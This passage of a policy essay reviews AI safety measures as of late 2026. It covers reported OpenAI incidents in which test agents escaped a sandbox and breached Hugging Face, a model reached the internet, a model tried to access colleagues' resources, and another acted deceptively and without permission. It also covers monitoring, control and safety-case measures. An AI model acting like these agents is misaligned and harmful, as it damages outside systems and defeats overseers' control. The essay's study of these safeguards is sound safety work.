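OpenAI has described several failures from that year. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports on a model that could work on a problem for a long time without help. During limited use by employees, the model took kinds of unwanted actions that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored access for some staff.

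In the most serious incident, also in July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and, more than a day later, breached Hugging Face's systems. In September, a model in training reached the live internet despite the stronger isolation OpenAI had introduced after July.

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face breach by pausing its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then checked each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required stronger sandboxes for any code a model had written. It had also redesigned its networks so that one compromised part would not by itself give a model internet access.

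The same post shows how monitoring had been too narrow. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored employees' use of its best models and its largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model had tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as its Sol model. After deciding on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The April 2025 framework's rule on safeguards during development therefore applied too late for the July incident.

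By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It depends most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave. Models used by employees need wider access to be useful, which according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* can include the internet, Slack and the company's code. For these models, the article reports, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment, controls in the surrounding system, and live monitoring.

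### How good the evidence for the new safeguards is

OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying records of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff could have taken another half hour to stop the work and still had more than a day to spare.

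A replay is a fairly easy test, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. It also can't show how agents would have behaved if they had known about the monitoring. The September incident is better evidence, because nobody had planned it. The monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The isolation failed, so the incident is evidence against relying on it alone and for having a second safeguard behind it.

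OpenAI also replayed some of the long-running model's earlier misbehaviour. The new safeguards caught considerably more of it, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, a model tried and failed to get into other employees' computing resources. An outside reviewer might have rated that case as more serious.

All of this evidence comes from the company whose safeguards failed, and there is no comparison group. But the case for isolation doesn't depend on a precise estimate of its effect, because the incidents showed that a model can harm outsiders before its release. A framework that applies safeguards only at release doesn't cover that earlier period.

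GPT-6.1 Astra is another example of how deciding not to release a model doesn't end the risk from using it internally. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped the planned release because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company still hoped to train future models from the same base.

### OpenAI's safety-case proposal

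The idea of an AI safety case predates the incidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl, Schuett and colleagues, proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for applying the idea to reinforcement learning. They cover technical safeguards, the way a company makes decisions, and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the technical measures:

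- People and AI agents check the training tasks, so that a model doesn't earn rewards for cheating.
- Developers track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which training can't continue.
- Automated graders don't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning could learn to hide its intentions.
- Versions of the model from partway through training try to break out of the sandbox, so that engineers can close any gaps.
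- Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can edit.
- A live monitor alerts the person on call and pauses the run automatically if necessary.

On decision-making, the guidelines call for written dissents that describe how the run might go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve the run. After an incident, the company should look for the root cause and disclose what it finds.

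The guidelines don't cover employees' use of a model or its public release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about a given context, so a good safety case for training a model would not show that staff can safely give it access to their files.

thezvi called the guidelines a good aspirational list and thought that carrying them out fully would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. But he doubted that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto as well, and wanted attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He also worried about the habit of enumerating risks, which can miss any that nobody thought to list.

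Another objection comes from Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes. He thinks OpenAI assumes that training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He argues that outsiders are entitled to expect that training won't interfere with their systems at all, and that it is up to OpenAI to meet that expectation. thezvi replies that some damage could be acceptable if it were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if it could be catastrophic. Before a safety case could settle this, somebody would have to decide how much risk to outsiders is acceptable.

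In November OpenAI said it had introduced a safety case process. On 30 November it proposed limits for the whole industry, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common rules. California's November report also recommends standards that apply during training. Drafters could once drop isolation from their lists, and it is now one of OpenAI's main safeguards, but as of December 2026 most of the detail is still in company posts and proposals.

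### Changing what training text says about AI

The internet contains a lot of writing about AI systems that lie, seek power or turn on their creators. A model trained on this text and then told to act as an AI assistant might imitate those systems. The proposed remedy is to add training text in which AI systems behave well.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trace their interest in this idea to essays by Alex Turner, Joe Carlsmith and two pseudonymous writers, the earliest from 2022. They describe their work as the first controlled study of the idea.

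The measure hardly appears in the documents that drafters use. Uuk and colleagues don't include it among their 27 measures. Their "data curation" means removing bad material and ensuring quality, and their "harmlessness training" corrects a model's behaviour after pretraining. The European code's examples include filtering training data and training a model to refuse certain requests. These are similar to the measure, but neither adds text about well-behaved AI. Most of these documents came out before the experiment, so their drafters had little reason to include the measure. It is unclear whether any company has since added it to a framework.

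Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the training text, including news stories, research papers and science fiction. The AI characters in these documents made bad choices in one model's set and good choices in the other's.

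The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Some scenarios covered the same subjects as the artificial documents, and others came from textbooks that the researchers had kept out of those documents.

| Training data | Bad choices, matched scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
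|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the more persuasive result, because the model had not been trained on artificial documents about those scenarios. The effect also persisted after further training meant to make the models helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Developers might be able to use the method without restarting pretraining, since adding the documents only in the final 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

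Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell slightly, by two to four percentage points. Adding the documents throughout training lowered the score on one test of physical common sense from 66% to 55%, but the loss was smaller when the researchers added them late.

The evidence that bad stories make models worse is weaker. Adding them had no effect on the textbook scenarios, and after the later safety training, the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that a model trained on clear examples of bad behaviour may be easier to correct. This fits the earlier finding that removing toxic text can backfire, so a drafter shouldn't simply tell developers to delete pessimistic writing about AI.

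The good result also calls for caution. Picking the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task with real tools, and these models were too weak for a realistic test. A model may have learned which answer an AI is supposed to give without becoming any less likely to misbehave. The researchers had the resources to train most versions only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. They also didn't use the kinds of reinforcement learning that leading developers now rely on. And the method didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

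O'Brien also co-wrote the earlier *Deep Ignorance*, in which removing text worked and adding false biology documents did not. In this study, adding text worked much better than removing it. These results would be expected if removing text is best for suppressing facts and adding examples is best for shaping conduct, but two sets of experiments on small models can't establish that.

As of December 2026, this measure belongs in the "only in research" category. The current evidence is too far removed from how leading models behave to support a requirement. A developer could try the measure cheaply on an existing model, and a drafter could ask for the results.

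### Protection against financial conflicts of interest

People who decide whether a model is safe enough to release may own shares that would rise in value if it is released. A company can limit such holdings, give the decision to people without a stake, or cap what investors can earn.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. In 2019 it capped investors' returns and allowed only a minority of its board to hold financial stakes. Board members with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the company's mission. OpenAI ended the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

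Only three of the 13 documents that Saeri and colleagues examined contain measures of this kind. The researchers' examples include limits on individual stakes, protection from shareholder pressure, and plans to redistribute windfall profits. Such measures are probably rare partly because the executives who approve a company's framework would be restricting their own wealth, but no record shows that this was their reason.

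This is the only one of the four measures that had relevant evidence behind it before AI companies adopted it. The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year randomised experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

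The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from removing the financial tie and how much from the checks. It is still stronger evidence than most measures in AI safety documents have, because it used random assignment and measured the harm itself.

Medicine offers more evidence of the problem than of the remedy. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often when the manufacturer had sponsored them. Some of that difference could arise because companies test their more promising products.

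The evidence on executives' own stakes is weaker. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, found more product-safety problems at companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in stock options. Companies that take more risks may also prefer to pay in options, so this doesn't prove that the options caused the problems. No study appears to compare AI companies with and without such rules, and there are probably too few leading companies for the comparison to be useful.

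Current rules on conflicts of interest mostly concern outsiders. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, and the European code requires independent evaluators to be financially independent of the developer. California's November report suggests that the state could assign evaluators to developers. This resembles part of the Gujarat experiment, so the proposal has more support than the evidence from AI alone provides. Limits on how many shares the people who run AI companies can own have much less support, and few documents discuss them.

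### Listing compared with evidence

| Measure | Where documents list it | Best evidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Guidance since 2023; later the European code and others | Direct experiment on small models in 2025 | Widely listed, mostly optional |
| Isolation and limits on internal use | 2023 survey; dropped from the 2024 list; partly covered in company frameworks | Real incidents and one company's replays | Strict practice at OpenAI; wider rules proposed |
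| Changing what training text says about AI | Not among the 27 measures of Uuk and colleagues | Controlled experiment on small models in 2026 | Research |
| Protection against financial conflicts | Three of 13 documents | Randomised experiment on pollution auditors | Some rules for outside reviewers, few for company leaders |

These four cases illustrate that whether a framework lists a measure can differ from whether evidence supports it, but they don't show how common each pattern is. A researcher would need to trace a random sample of measures to find that out.
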